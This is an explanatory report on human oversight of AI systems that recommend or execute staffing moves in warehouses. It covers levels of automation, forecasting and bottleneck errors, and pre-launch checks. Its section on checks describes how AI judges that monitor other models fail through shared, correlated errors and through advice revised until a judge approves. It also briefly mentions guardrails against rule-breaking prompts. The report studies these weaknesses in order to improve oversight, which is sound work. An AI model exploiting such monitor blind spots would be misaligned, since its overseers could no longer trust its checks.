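# Human oversight of agentic AI systems that recommend actions in warehouses

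## Warehouse work and the systems that advise its managers

Some large warehouses now use AI systems that analyze data from the building, predict where work will back up and recommend specific actions, such as moving two people from packing to sorting. Each recommendation goes to a manager in the building who can act on it, which can change workers' tasks, where they work or how fast they work. Human oversight here means that the manager judges the recommendation before it takes effect, and changes or refuses it when it looks wrong. How much control this gives the manager depends on the software, the time available and what the employer permits. The systems are new, and most public information about them comes from the companies that build or sell them.

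### From the receiving dock to the truck

Work at Amazon's fulfillment center in Kent, Washington, follows the usual order. Bloomberg Businessweek reported from the building in 2021, and *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) describes a July 2026 tour. Both put the center's capacity at about a million items a day.

Work starts at the receiving dock, where workers wheel mobile conveyor belts up to the trucks and unload goods onto them by the box or pallet. Software scans each item, lists it for sale and triggers payment to the supplier. In a typical warehouse, the scan also creates an entry in the warehouse management system, which records stock, orders and tasks and supplies most of the data for any advice a manager later gets. Workers then place the items on tall shelving units, called pods, beside a fence that separates the workers from the robots.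 When a customer orders an item, a robot drives the right pod to a picking station, where a worker takes the item out, puts it in a bin and sends it down the line. At Kent, automated packaging machines do part of the packing.

The last stage is the outbound dock, where people and machines sort packages and load them for the next leg of the journey (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*). Sorting can also include earlier work. The Amazon sortation system that Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied in *Learning to Staff* takes in single products and puts out packages ready for delivery, using several parallel lines that each have several stages.

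Conveyors and buffers (places where work waits between two stages) connect the stages, so a problem at one stage can spread to the others. When the buffer after a stage fills, the people upstream slow down because they have nowhere to put finished items. When it empties, the people downstream run out of work. The stage with the least capacity, called the bottleneck, limits the output of the whole building. Suppose pickers can send 1,000 items an hour, packers can handle 800 and sorters 900. The building ships 800 an hour, and faster picking only lengthens the queue in front of packing. Adding three packers might raise packing to 950, but sorting would then limit output to 900, or to less if the three came from sorting.

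### What a manager decides during a shift

In 2021, managers at Kent monitored the warehouse from nine screens that staff call the quarterback desk. The screens showed robots as blue dots, people as yellow figures and conveyors as green lines. The building then had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers. Across the industry, a warehouse manager supervised about 10 workers in 2012 and almost twice as many in 2020, according to federal labor statistics cited by Bloomberg Businessweek.

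Much of a warehouse manager's job is deciding where people work. *Learning to Staff* describes a sortation system whose managers watch throughput rates, buffer levels and queue lengths, and shift workers between stages or lines. They also choose how many lines to run, because closing an understaffed line and spreading its workers over the others can be better than running every line slowly. Each move reduces output, since the worker has to leave a station, walk to another and adjust to a different task. But never moving anyone reduces output too. In a simulator that Kujanpää and colleagues built by hand, a fixed staffing plan produced 4.6 percent less than the managers' recorded decisions. The simulator's predictions of total throughput were off by a weighted average of 9.5 percent, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

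Managers also decide which orders go first. Many warehouses release orders to the floor in waves, which are batches that share a departure time or a carrier. A late truck or a missing product can force a manager to rearrange the waves.

When equipment malfunctions, someone has to decide whether to keep running it or stop it. Under Amazon's written procedure for the outbound dock, for example, staff may shut down a robot with a faulty suction cup if the remaining capacity can handle the flow of items, or if the robot makes so many errors that running it is worse than stopping it.

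Some of the information relevant to these choices is never entered into a computer. Both Amazon papers are about systems for such decisions, and in the staffing study Kujanpää and colleagues concede that managers have a good deal of tacit knowledge that is missing from the data. For example, a manager may know that one of the two people the software recommends moving came back from an injury last week.

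### Dashboards, forecasts, recommenders and executors

Software can take over more or less of this work. A dashboard shows data, such as the number of items waiting at packing (640, for example). A forecast predicts what will happen, such as the packing buffer filling by 2:40 at the present rate. A recommender proposes an action, such as moving two people from sorting to packing now. An executor carries the action out, for instance by sending the two workers new assignments. One product can do all of these things. If the manager does nothing, everyone stays where they are under a recommender, but an executor may move them anyway.

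Warehouses used software to recommend actions before the current generation of AI. Amazon managers once planned staffing with Excel and instinct. From about 2014, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, the company flew its spreadsheet experts to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program named AutoFlow. Early versions proposed putting half an employee at one station and half at another. In spring 2019 executives told the managers at Kent to rely on AutoFlow's recommendations, which refreshed every 15 minutes, and to override them only if they saw something go wrong. At first the program overreacted to small shifts in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back again a couple of hours later. It improved over time, though the article gives no measurements of the improvement.

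A program like AutoFlow answers one question on a fixed schedule. An agentic system plans several steps toward a goal and chooses its own queries and tools. It is usually built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write. To find out why packages are piling up, such a system might check the conveyor sensors, look up similar incidents and then, depending on what it finds, compare staffing at the next stage with staffing an hour ago. This makes the system more flexible, but it also makes the manager's job harder in one respect, because two recommendations that look alike may rest on quite different evidence.

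*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a standard framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It has four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. These correspond roughly to the dashboard, the forecast, the recommender and the executor. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can gather data with no human help and still leave every decision to a person. For decisions and actions, the paper uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank first drew up in 1978.

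| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
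| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, with no regard to the person |

A plain staffing recommender sits at level 4. Adding an approve button takes it to level 5, and adding a countdown takes it to level 6. These can look almost identical on a screen, but if a manager is busy freeing a jammed conveyor and misses the message, the workers on the list stay where they are at level 5 and are all moved at level 6. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A manager who used to look for bottlenecks and now checks whether a program has identified them correctly is doing a different job, and may not be good at it.

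### Project Eluna

Amazon announced Project Eluna, which it describes as an agentic system for operations managers, in October 2025, just before its busiest season. Amazon says these managers monitor dozens of dashboards while they respond to breakdowns and reallocate resources. Eluna combines live and historical data from across a building, predicts bottlenecks and recommends actions. Managers can also ask it questions in ordinary language, and Amazon gives the example "Where should we shift people to avoid a bottleneck?"

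Amazon planned to pilot Eluna at one fulfillment center in Tennessee over the 2025 holidays, beginning with sortation. On a second page, Amazon says it later aims to use Eluna for maintenance schedules and ergonomic rotations, which move employees between tasks to reduce physical strain. As Amazon describes it on both pages, Eluna is near level 4, and the manager makes the decision. Amazon also promises managers a lighter mental load and more time to coach their teams, but gives no figures for either.

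No results from the Tennessee pilot appear to be public. In a note added to its announcement on February 25, 2026, Amazon said that it no longer uses Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms that it had introduced alongside Eluna. The note does not mention Eluna, and Blue Jay's end is weak evidence about it. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes the decision to the expense and difficulty of manufacturing the robot and to its poor fit with warehouse workflows. Eluna is software, so the manufacturing problems do not apply to it.

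*Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026), a later technical paper, describes an Amazon system of the same name that is in daily use, but does not mention Tennessee. The system works through standard operating procedures, the written instructions that staff follow to diagnose and fix a problem. The paper covers two applications. In one warehouse, the system investigates trouble on the conveyors around robotic stations. It has handled roughly 8,000 triggers there, which led to 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. The paper reports that early feedback points to a 300 percent speedup in resolving problems, but does not explain how the speedup was measured.

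The other application handles requests about stock that has, for example, expired or been damaged. The system reads the request, checks the inventory and submits an order to pick the item, leaving a worker only the physical inspection. A wrong pick wastes labor and blocks the queue. Experienced staff reviewed 410 of these requests, and Liu and colleagues estimate from the reviews that the system got 94.4 percent of them right. All 410 came from one building on one day. The reviewers divided the requests among themselves, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed on the same request. They also saw the system's reasoning as they reviewed, which may have inclined them to accept its answer.

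Neither application tells a manager where to put people, so the question in Amazon's announcement still has no public test on a warehouse floor. *Learning to Staff* comes closest. It proposes software whose suggestions managers would evaluate, modify or override, but it tests those suggestions only in simulation. The paper's best policy raised throughput 2.4 percent above managers' recorded decisions in one pair of simulators. A language model with extra training on staffing data raised it 0.6 percent in the hand-built simulator. Kujanpää and colleagues caution against reading the larger figure as evidence that the policy outperforms human managers. A live manager would respond as the simulated shift drifted away from the real one, but the recorded decisions are fixed.

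Amazon has gone beyond recommendations. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents* describes an agent that builds on Eluna's design and handles alarms at an outbound dock. It follows a procedure with 44 decision points and 19 possible actions, which range from minor ones, such as sending an alert or changing the flow of items, to equipment shutdowns and staffing changes. Kujanpää and colleagues write that the agent executes the action once it has found a cause. For a staffing change, that presumably means sending an instruction, since people still have to walk to the new station. The company has used the agent's current set of tools on more than 5,000 live alarms. Staff define the permitted actions and approve each new version of the tools, and the procedure sets extra conditions on the most disruptive actions. People therefore exercise much of their judgment when they set the rules for handling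 alarms, rather than when each alarm occurs.

### Other products, and Gartner's category

Other developers sell comparable systems, and their announcements often don't make clear whether the systems only advise or also act. Manhattan Associates (2025), which makes warehouse management systems, announced a group of agents in May 2025, including a Labor Optimizer, and promised they would perform tasks autonomously. When the agents went on general sale in January 2026, Manhattan named the power management company Eaton as an early customer. Eaton uses a Wave Coordinator and a Labor Agent and, according to Manhattan, now gets its workers to the right zone more nimbly. The two companies also built a Dock Agent to monitor workflow.

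*Manhattan Associates Adds Three AI Agents and Fulfillment Simulation to Active Omni*, a summary on an investors' website, describes interactive agents that assist people in particular roles and autonomous agents that monitor operations and fix problems without human intervention. According to the summary, the Labor Agent "optimizes workforce deployment based on pending work", which could mean either that it suggests changes to a manager or that it reassigns workers automatically.

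Blue Yonder, which also sells supply chain software, is more open about its direction. *Supply chain operations turns agentic* (Hof, 2026), which carries a disclosure note, reports an interview with Chris Burchett, the company's head of generative AI. Burchett said the company's agents, including one for warehouse operations, had grown from monitoring and analytics toward "more autonomous actions". In the article's example, stock runs short for orders already in the warehouse, and an agent can decide what needs doing first and then do it. Burchett gave no figures for how often the agent acts or how often it is wrong.

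The research firm Gartner calls the systems in this middle ground "suggestive and semiautonomous agents". MHL News, a trade publication, lists them among four AI trends that Gartner expects to change warehousing, along with better versions of traditional optimization, generative AI for operations, and physical agents such as robots that pick and pack. Suggestive and semiautonomous agents analyze data and then recommend multistep workflows or partly execute them, "while maintaining human oversight". This definition covers both a program that only suggests a move and one that has already begun it, and it includes human oversight but does not describe it. Federica Stufano, a Gartner analyst, advises companies to begin with proven uses such as labor forecasting and slotting (choosing a storage place for each product) and to expand into agents where they can improve decisions and productivity.

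## How a recommendation is produced

To recommend an action such as "Move one packer to sorting now", the software collects data from the building, forecasts the coming work, finds the stage that limits output and compares ways to relieve it. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong recommendation that reads just like a correct one.

NVIDIA's Multi-Agent Intelligent Warehouse is open-source software designed to cover the whole process. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* explains how the parts work together. In its announcements, NVIDIA doesn't name any warehouse that runs the software, and all the performance figures are NVIDIA's own.

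### From a question to an answer

NVIDIA's launch announcement gives the example of a supervisor who asks, "Why is packing slow?" The assistant checks data on equipment, task queues and staffing, identifies the bottleneck, shows the evidence and recommends an action such as rebalancing the work.

The question first passes through guardrails, filters that block certain requests. NVIDIA counts 88 patterns in five categories, although its counts for each category add up to 70. The categories cover attempts to make the language model break its rules, breaches of safety, security and compliance, and questions unrelated to the warehouse. No category covers whether a recommendation would raise output.

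A planner then identifies the question's topic, breaks the question into steps and picks one or more specialized agents. The system looks up what it has stored from earlier in the conversation so that it can interpret a follow-up such as "and on the other line?" Next, it retrieves figures such as sensor readings from a database, and passages from manuals and procedures through a search that matches text by meaning. The agents can also call tools, which are functions that fetch live data from another system or make a change in it. Finally, a language model writes the answer.

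| Agent | Main work, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Planner | Routes the question, splits it into steps, answers simple questions itself |
| Equipment | Tracks forklifts, mobile robots and conveyors; checks sensor readings and maintenance |
| Operations coordination | Manages tasks, waves and staffing; diagnoses bottlenecks and executes fixes |
| Safety | Enforces procedures; handles incidents and alerts |
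| Forecasting | Predicts demand and stock shortages; issues restocking recommendations |
| Document processing | Extracts data from shipping papers and invoices |

The launch announcement describes the assistant as an adviser, but the technical description says the operations agent also executes fixes. That would put it at level 5 or higher on the ten-level scale of automation. NVIDIA doesn't specify which fixes the agent can execute or whether a manager has to approve them first. The software has five user roles with different permissions, so a company can limit which accounts can assign work. But these permissions only control who can start an action, and a supervisor with permission may still never see the individual moves.

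*Building an Agentic Warehouse Management System* (Mello, 2026) describes a smaller demonstration with tighter limits on its agent, which decides when to restock. The program works through the agent's plan one task at a time and gives the agent only the tools for the current task, which limits the damage it can do if it makes a mistake. Errors can still spread, because the published loop marks a task as completed once it returns a result, right or wrong, and then goes on to the next.

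### What the records leave out

NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Intelligent Warehouse* can draw on data from warehouse management systems, business planning software, sensors, barcode scanners and time clocks, according to its product page. In Amazon's staffing research, Kujanpää and colleagues used a narrower set of data. For every five minutes of a shift, they had each worker's anonymized ID and role, the output rate of each stage and the level of each buffer. They trained their software on nearly 42,000 hours of this data. A low output rate does not by itself explain why a stage is slow.

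Some rules that matter to a decision are not in the live data. A warehouse may store goods for several companies, so the agent in *Agentic WMS* (Mello, 2026) looks up the policies of the company that owns the stock before it decides on restocking. Without that step, a system could give advice that is consistent with the stock count but violates the company's contract.

Records also go out of date at different speeds. A conveyor sensor may report every second, while a worker who has just changed stations still counts as a packer until someone updates the assignment. NVIDIA's design keeps recent results in a cache (a temporary store) so that it can answer in under a second, but a cached staffing count is wrong as soon as someone changes stations. Eluna stores findings from earlier investigations, which can also go out of date. These findings expire after a set time so that an old conclusion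 does not stop the agent from investigating again.

Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors in Eluna's conveyor work to gaps in the written procedures and poor source data, rather than to the agent's reasoning. They do not say how many errors there were. If they are right, a better language model would not have prevented these errors.

### Forecasts and Little's law

To predict where work will back up, software needs to relate the length of a queue to the time that items spend in it. The standard tool is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961:

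L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of items in the queue, λ (lambda) is the average number arriving per hour and W is the average time an item spends there. If 640 parcels are waiting at packing and 800 an hour pass through, a parcel waits about 640 / 800 = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. A parcel that joins the queue now will therefore miss a truck that leaves in 40 minutes.

The law describes averages over a period in which about as many items leave as arrive. For a queue that is still growing, it is simpler and more useful to subtract the departure rate from the arrival rate. If 1,000 parcels an hour arrive at packing and 800 leave, the queue grows by 200 an hour, and a buffer with room for 100 more will be full in half an hour.

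The accuracy of these calculations depends on the forecast of arrivals. NVIDIA combines six forecasting models and reports that the forecasts differ from actual demand by 15.8 percent on average (the mean absolute percentage error). It does not say what data it used for testing or how far ahead the forecasts were made. The installation instructions include a script that generates an artificial demand history for demonstrations, so the error figure may not come from a real warehouse. NVIDIA also claims about 82 percent accuracy but does not define accuracy.

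A forecast error of about 15 percent can reverse a decision. Suppose a building can handle 5,400 parcels an hour and the forecast is 6,000, so the software looks for extra capacity. If only 5,200 arrive, the building didn't need the extra capacity, and moving workers to provide it wasted their time.

Predicting total output is also easier than predicting where work will pile up. The hand-built simulator in Amazon's staffing study was less accurate for the four buffers than for total throughput, with buffer errors of 16.5 to 62.7 percent. The highest figure exaggerates the problem because that buffer is normally almost empty, so an error of a few items is a large percentage. A second kind of simulator, which learned from past shifts, was more accurate for the buffers, with errors of 6.7 to 25.6 percent, but less accurate for total throughput.

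### Finding the bottleneck and choosing a remedy

A stage's capacity is the number of workers there times the number of items each can handle in an hour. When there are more orders than the building can process, its output equals the bottleneck's capacity.

In one example line, 30 packers handle 200 parcels an hour each and feed 20 sorters who handle 270 each. The packers can handle 6,000 parcels an hour and the sorters 5,400, so the line's output is 5,400. Moving packers to sorting raises sorting capacity and lowers packing capacity. The last column of the table gives the output when a faulty label printer slows every packer to 185 parcels an hour.

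| Packers moved | Packing capacity | Sorting capacity | Output | Output with the faulty printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| 1 | 5,800 | 5,670 | 5,670 | 5,365 |
| 2 | 5,600 | 5,940 | 5,600 | 5,180 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 6,210 | 5,400 | 4,995 |

When the printer works, the best choice is to move one packer, which adds 270 parcels an hour. Moving a second makes packing the bottleneck, and moving a third cancels the gain.

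If the printer is faulty but the fault isn't in any record, the software still recommends moving one packer and predicts an increase of 270 parcels an hour. But the 29 remaining packers can handle only 5,365 parcels an hour, so the building's output falls by 35.

Live output data would not reveal the fault before the move. Once the buffer between the two stages is full, packers can pass on parcels only as fast as the sorters take them, which is 5,400 an hour, or 180 per packer. The records would show 180 with either printer. The software must therefore get its figure of 200 from somewhere else, such as last month's average, which can't reflect a fault that began this morning. The move raises output only if each packer can handle more than about 186 parcels an hour (5,400 divided by 29). Overestimating that rate by 7 or 8 percent is enough to make the advice wrong, and a manager who has just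 walked past the printer may be the only person able to notice.

The sorting rate of the worker who moves is also uncertain. Someone who hasn't sorted for months may handle 150 parcels an hour at first rather than 270. The move would still help if the printer were working, but it would add only 150 parcels an hour, and nothing until the worker reached the new station.

Software can also look for the bottleneck by utilization, the share of time a stage is busy. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) takes this approach to simulated production lines. In one of its sample questions, the correct answer is that bottling is the bottleneck, with a utilization of 59.75 percent. Bottling may well be the busiest stage, but if it is idle for the other 40 percent or so of the time, more workers there might not raise output, because the line could be short of orders or materials.

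The number of possible staffing arrangements grows quickly with the number of workers when software accounts for each person's speed and training. Fifty interchangeable people can be divided between two stages in only 51 ways, but treating each person separately allows more than a quadrillion arrangements. One of Amazon's experimental staffing programs avoids searching through them all by deciding about each worker independently. It moves a worker only if it assigns a probability below 0.1 to that worker staying. Kujanpää and colleagues acknowledge that treating the moves as independent is a simplification. In the packing example, moving any one packer is a good idea, but moving three at once achieves nothing.

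The program also needs the right goal. If its only goal is to clear the queue in front of sorting, it ranks moving three packers above moving one, because sorting capacity rises to 6,210 parcels an hour and fewer parcels arrive from packing. The queue shrinks and the sorting manager's screen looks fine, but the building still ships 5,400 parcels an hour. Total throughput is also an incomplete goal. Kujanpää and colleagues note that managers' real preferences reflect other factors that their simulator does not capture.

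Sometimes there are too few people in the building for moving workers between stages to help. Amazon sets staffing levels earlier, during labor planning. AWS, its cloud computing division, describes a platform that supports this planning at more than 100 sort centers in North America and is meant to lead to "hands-off-the-wheel" planning. A system that recommends moves on the floor can only work with the staff that the plan provides.

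### Advice that changes faster than people can move

Software can produce a recommendation in seconds, but carrying it out takes minutes. Suppose the software updates its recommendation every five minutes, and a worker needs twelve minutes to finish the current parcel, walk to sorting and log in there. At 2:00 it recommends moving one packer to sorting. At 2:05 the records still show 20 sorters and a long queue, so it recommends moving one more, and at 2:10 it does so again. If the manager follows all three recommendations, the line ends up with 27 packers and 23 sorters and puts out 5,400 parcels an hour, the same as before. Once the records show all three moves, the software recommends sending two people back.

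Each recommendation was correct for the staffing in the records. The manager could not tell that the second message repeated the first unless the screen also showed that a move was already under way. A designer can prevent this by having the system count workers at their new station as soon as the manager accepts the move. Early versions of Amazon's AutoFlow also sent workers back and forth, but in response to small shifts in demand.

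Training can also make a model recommend too many moves. This happened in an early experiment by Kujanpää and colleagues, who built a language model's training data from situations in which the chosen action had raised output. The data favored moving people over leaving them where they were. The researchers then ran pairs of actions briefly in the simulator and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher output, so it could learn that keeping the current staffing is often best.

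### Errors by the language model

A language model can misread correct data and recommend the wrong action. If it swaps the two work rates in the packing example, moving nine packers appears to be the best plan, but doing so would cut output from 5,400 parcels an hour to 4,200. Most managers would question a request to move nine people, but they could overlook a smaller error.

One remedy is to have software do the arithmetic instead of the model. Eluna's model writes short programs that filter the data, do the sums and compare the results with fixed limits, and then reads only the outcome. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) supports this division of labor with evidence from industrial maintenance. It compares three ways of answering the same 139 questions about equipment. Fixed queries written into the software got 99 percent right,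 a language model that wrote its own database queries got 82 to 83 percent, and an existing agent got 65 percent. However, fixed queries can only answer questions that somebody has foreseen.

Another difficulty with flexible agents is that one wrong answer can misdirect every step that follows. *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLM Reasoning to Identify Operational Bottlenecks* (Parekh et al., 2025) describes an agent that searches warehouse simulation output for bottlenecks. The agent breaks a question into smaller ones that depend on each other. *Warehouse Planning Assistant*, an account of the same work, explains that it writes a database query for each one. If such an agent got each of ten steps right 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

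Eluna's designers tried to reduce such errors by limiting what the model sees. They turned each written procedure into a graph of linked steps, and the main agent sees only the steps it can reach from the current problem. It passes individual checks to sub-agents, which start without any earlier context. In a test on conveyor problems, the same language model got the full set of actions right about 15 percent more often this way than when a single agent saw the entire procedure. Amazon published only relative scores, so the actual accuracy isn't known. The correct answers came from a conventional program that followed the same procedure, so the test measured how well the system followed the procedure, not whether the procedure led to the best remedy.

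The model may also give a cause that the data do not support. Suppose packing is slow because two people are absent, but printer trouble appears often in past reports. The model might then give the printer as the cause, and the manager, finding this plausible, would send a technician to fix a working printer.

### How agents do on logistics tasks

Language models without special training did poorly in *Learning to Staff*. Kujanpää and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, a written summary of each situation and tried seven ways of instructing it. In simulation, its decisions produced 2.0 to 3.5 percent less output than the managers' recorded decisions, but more than never moving anyone. Adding examples of good decisions made the results worse, because models copied the moves in the examples instead of working out what the current situation required. Qwen2.5 is far behind today's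 leading models, so these figures are weak evidence of how the best current systems would do.

Tests of looking up information are more common than tests of staffing. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) used a simulated database of customer, fulfillment and warehouse orders to test models on questions that experts answer by following a written procedure. The hardest questions took more than 25 steps and up to seven tools. Models were scored on the share of the required information they retrieved. Without the procedure, GPT-5-mini scored highest of 19 models, at 46.93 percent. It also scored highest with the procedure, at 86.73 percent, but GPT-4o's score fell from 20.40 to 16.32 percent. Guan and colleagues found that many models stopped before finishing the procedure, even when they were given it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may stop early less often.

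Newer models still have trouble acting on what they find. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put 16 recent models in charge of buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days. The task is purchasing rather than warehouse floor work, but its data can mislead in a similar way. When a shelf is empty, the sales records leave out the customers who would have bought something, just as a full buffer hides how fast packers could work.

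A simple, fixed rule that orders enough from the cheapest supplier to cover expected sales earned an average of $6,412 per 90-day quarter. Only three of the models earned more on average, led by GPT-6 Astra with $7,749, and the worst model lost $8,667. A conventional program based on wholesalers' practice earned $10,795.

The models' notes help explain why. In 136 cases a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand, and in 107 of them it then stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. The test also included customers who order less after the buyer fails to deliver in full. In 69 of the 323 runs with such customers, the models noted this connection in writing, and in only 12 of those did they also protect all customers from further shortages within three days. In one run Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the falling orders on outside demand, and it took another five weeks to act. The models' actions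 in these runs often didn't follow from their diagnoses, but a manager who sees a sound diagnosis on the screen could easily assume that the recommended action follows from it.

Giving a model a properly calculated recommendation does not necessarily help. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) reports a stock-ordering test of 60 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.559 alone and 0.560 after seeing the order a standard formula recommended. A separate planning method scored 0.598. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tests whether language models acting as inventory managers show common human biases. Guan and colleagues report that it found the bullwhip effect, in which buyers overreact to small changes in demand, causing larger swings for their suppliers. A staffing recommender with the same tendency would move workers back and forth in response to small changes in workload.

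Language models can also improve a warehouse without giving live advice. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents take a general program for directing robots and adapt it to a floor modeled on an existing automated warehouse. Engineers can review the code changes for as long as they need before any robot follows them, whereas a manager who gets a staffing recommendation mid-shift has to decide while the queue grows.

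## Checks on a recommendation before anyone acts on it

A company can test a recommender before launch, have software check each recommendation in the seconds before it appears, and leave the remaining checks to the manager. Each check misses some errors, and checks that rely on the same records tend to miss the same ones.

### Old data and hard limits

The simplest check is to compare the age of each figure with how quickly it changes. If a figure is too old, the software can fetch it again or withhold the recommendation. The software can also compare two records of the same thing. For example, if the warehouse management system lists 30 packers but only 27 packing stations have scanned a parcel in the past five minutes, three packers may be on a break or working elsewhere. These checks can't detect anything that nobody recorded, such as the faulty label printer in the packing example.

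The software should then test the move against hard limits, which are rules that no gain in output can outweigh. The worker must be trained for the new station and get rest breaks on time, and the old station must keep enough people to run safely. Ordinary code can apply these rules after the language model makes its recommendation, so a mistake by the model can't disable them. The code must also count moves already under way, because two moves that are each safe alone may together leave a stage short of workers.

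Filters on the conversation don't check the recommended action. The guardrail check that NVIDIA describes in detail runs on the user's question, so it would not detect that the answer proposes sending an untrained worker to a forklift.

It is worth testing the limits against a bad forecast as well as the expected one. Siddiqui and Perera (2026), in *RehearsalBench*, had language models plan changes at simulated bank call centers and ran every plan under expected, adverse and favorable conditions. A plan that broke the bank's minimum service requirement in any of the three earned no credit, however much money it saved.

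A limit works only if the relevant fact, such as an expired forklift certificate, is on record. A recommended move can also satisfy every limit without achieving anything.

### Trying the move in a digital twin

A digital twin is a software model of a building that updates with live data. To check a staffing move, the software copies the current state, simulates the next hour with and without the move, and compares the output. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a laboratory controller that must run the agent's commands on a copy of the laboratory's current state before any physical action. *AI-Driven Digital Twin Framework for Warehouse Logistics Automation Optimization* (2026) uses a simulated warehouse with 16 racks and 500 products to compare storage policies before anyone changes the real one, but it doesn't test staffing moves.

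A digital twin can include effects that the recommender's calculation leaves out. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives examples from data centers, such as the time coolant flow takes to stabilize. The equivalent in a warehouse is the time a worker needs to change stations.

Siddiqui and Perera give a good example of how to build and validate a simulator. They estimated call patterns from one bank's records for January to June 1999, then compared simulated results with the same bank's records for July to December and with records from a second bank. They report that the simulator reproduced the aggregate outcomes in both. They also ran every plan on the same simulated calls, so that a busy day could not make one plan look worse than another.

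Ten current language models forecast the effects of changes at these simulated centers. All of them got the direction of each effect right on average but overstated the size of several. For example, they predicted that offering callbacks would cut the average wait by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, but in the simulator it fell by 0.2 seconds. A recommender should therefore take its predicted gain from a validated simulation rather than the language model's own estimate.

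The simulation can be wrong too. Running both options on the same orders cancels some errors, but not an error that affects only one option. If the simulation overestimates how fast packers can work, as in the printer example, it inflates only the result with the move and appears to support the mistaken recommendation. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), which tests robots that sort instruments, warns that several checks can accept the same wrong evidence if they all rely on one biased simulation. It calls for independent physical measurements. In a warehouse, these could be packing rates from hours when the packers had room to work at full speed.

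A company that tests only the final output of a digital twin can't tell which part caused an error, so it helps to validate the parts separately. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) does this for a twin of UK airspace. It compares the data with the real world, the twin's replay with the data, and the predicted flight paths with the replay, before it turns to the AI agents that use them.

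### A second model as judge

A company can also have a second language model judge the first one's recommendation. The information the judge is given seems to matter more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, gave three judges the same texts with and without the source material. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. On one benchmark, where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

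The tests used public collections of text, but the reason also applies to staffing advice. A judge that reads only "Move one packer to sorting; output will rise by 270 parcels an hour" can't check whether the two work rates have been swapped. It needs the rates, the staffing counts and their times, but not the rest of the database. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11 percent of the source kept 98 percent of its ability to find errors. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms per correct answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

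Letting the system rewrite its advice until the judge approves can make the advice worse. When a model revised its answers on feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, the share of requirements it met fell from 84 to 70 percent. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87 percent.

Even a well-informed judge may share the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors. Using a judge from another vendor may not prevent this, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors and across two kinds of judge.

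An AI model reviewing a proposed staffing move is probably more useful if it is told to look for flaws than if it is asked whether the move looks correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether AI agents would succeed at 100 software repairs. Before the work began, the models all gave the same verdict on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared verdicts were right. When the models instead reviewed finished repairs with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on 44 percent, and 38 percent of the shared verdicts were right. Agreement between models was poor evidence of a correct verdict in both cases.

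### Shadow mode before launch

In shadow mode, the system runs on live data and records its advice, but nobody sees or acts on it. This tests the system as a whole, so it cannot stop a particular bad recommendation later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests, simulator stress tests and replay in a digital twin, and before a limited release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses of language models in clinical software.

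Running a system under live conditions exposes faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of AI agents that control robots. Isolated tests found 60 percent of the faults it detected, and shadow mode found the other 40. Faults in how an agent retried failed actions appeared only under live timing. A company would need to repeat the tests when it changes the language model or the written procedures, because an upgrade can break something that used to work.

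Shadow mode can test a forecast, but it can't show what the recommended action would have achieved. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a homelessness program in which a model listed 100 people at risk, 22 of whom used homelessness services over the following year. That tested the model's prediction, and the researchers planned a randomized trial to find out whether rental assistance would keep such people housed.

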